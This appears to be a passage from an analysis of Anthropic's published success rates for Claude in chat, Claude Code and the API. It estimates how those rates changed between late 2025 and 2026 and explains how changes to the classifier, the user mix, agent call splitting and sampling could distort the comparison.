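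The overall success rate can be estimated from the mix of newer and longer-standing users. Anthropic reports that 42% of all chats were personal, and Business Data Solutions puts the share at 44.3% among newer users and 40.3% among longer-standing ones. The overall figure is roughly midway between the two, which suggests that each group accounted for about half of the conversations. The shares for work and coursework suggest the same split. That puts overall success at about 70%, three points higher than in November.

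Easier tasks probably explain only part of the increase. The schooling needed to understand the average prompt fell by 0.3 years. In the November data, success fell by at most about one point for each additional year of schooling, so this change would raise success by at most about 0.3 points. Seven percent of conversations also moved from coursework to personal use. Even if the success rate were ten points higher for personal conversations than for coursework, this shift would add only 0.7 points. The two changes would leave about two points of the increase unexplained.

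Better models could explain the two-point difference. Most chats in Anthropic's November sample used Sonnet 4.5, while by February paying users chose the stronger Opus class for 51% of their chats. But a difference this small could also come from a change in how the classifier judges success.

Neither the two groups' rates nor the estimated average shows whether success still fell with complexity. Anthropic would need to repeat the January charts with the February conversations to see whether the slope had changed.

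Mertens and colleagues compared leading models from 2023 and 2024 with those from 2025 and found that the newer models did better by about the same amount on short and long tasks. By contrast, when larger and smaller models were released at the same time, the larger ones had their biggest advantage on short tasks. If Claude follows the same pattern between generations, each new generation should succeed more often overall but still do worse on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

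The drop in success on longer tasks would still shrink as success approached 100%. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted predicts that making a task ten times longer lowers success by 6.6 percentage points when it starts at 60%, but by less than 3 points when it starts at 90%.

In their data, the failure rate on tasks of five minutes to 24 hours halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, Claude's 33% failure rate in chat in November 2025 might fall to roughly 25% a year later on the same tasks. Progress on the Remote Labor Index has been much faster, so current models probably succeed at more of the same requests than Claude did in November 2025.

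Anthropic has said less about success in chat since then. Its June 2026 report covers autonomy, computing costs and reading levels, but the main text includes no success rates. In mid-November, Anthropic's Economic Index dashboard still listed 26 June as its last update.

### What breaks the comparison over time

A new classifier can change the measured success rate even if Claude's work stays the same. In the earlier example, a classifier that passed 90% of real successes and 30% of real failures turned a true rate of 62% into a measured 67%. If a new classifier passed 38% of failures instead, the measured rate would rise to 70%, which matches the entire estimated increase from November to February. A stricter classifier could hide real progress. If it passed only 20% of failures, the measured rate would stay at 67% even if the true rate rose from 62% to 67%.

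Changing the classifier can also alter Claude's apparent time horizon, because the classifier estimates how long each task would take. In the earlier example, Claude succeeded at 60% of half-hour tasks and 45% of eight-hour tasks, but the classifier estimated their lengths as one hour and five hours. A straight line drawn using those estimates reaches 50% success at 3.7 hours. If a new classifier estimated both lengths correctly, the line would reach 50% at 5.5 hours, and Claude's apparent time horizon would grow by half even though it completed no more tasks.

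Anthropic could measure these effects by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations. If the new classifier gave the November conversations a success rate of 70%, the same rate in February would show no improvement.

Changes in the mix of users are harder to adjust for. Anthropic reports that signups increased from around February and brought in more casual users. At the February success rates, average success would drop by 1.3 percentage points if the share of conversations from longer-standing users fell from 50% to 30%, even if everyone got the same results as before.

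The kinds of work people bring to Claude can change quickly too. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. If repairs succeed less often than writing, average success would rise without any change in Claude. Comparing success within each O\*NET task, and weighting each task the same in every period, would remove much of this effect, but would not help if people started bringing harder versions of the same task.

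The problem is more serious on the API. Claude Code splits each job into many calls, so the unit of measurement can change as Claude Code makes up more of the sample. The table shows what could happen if agents' calls grew from 20% to 50% of all records while the success rate for each kind of call stayed the same.

| Success on agents' calls | Success on other calls | API rate when agents make 20% of calls | API rate when agents make 50% of calls |
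|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 49% | 42% |
| 80% | 41% | 49% | 61% |

In the top row, the classifier marks most of an agent's intermediate steps as unfinished work, and the API success rate falls 7 points from the published 49%. In the bottom row, it counts small steps such as opening a file as successful tasks, and the rate rises 12 points from the same 49%. Without separate rates for agents and other software, a reader could not tell either change from a change in Claude's ability.

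Splitting jobs also affects the link between success and length. If an agent breaks a ten-hour project into 100 calls, the API sample may contain 100 short tasks instead of one long one. Claude could complete most of these steps and still fail the project, and the sample would show the successful steps but not the failed project. Claude Code's success rates avoid this problem because they cover whole sessions, but they can't be used to extend the API series, which counts single exchanges.

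Anthropic also changed the chat series for its June report, replacing the one-week samples with continuous sampling and combining chat with Cowork, its product for longer tasks. The timing of a sample matters because personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. The November and February samples both ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday, so weekends affected them equally.

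Adding Cowork could matter more. If 70% of chats and 60% of Cowork sessions succeeded, and Cowork made up a fifth of the combined sample, the overall rate would be 68%. That would look like a decline from February's estimated 70%, even though the success rate for chats had not changed.
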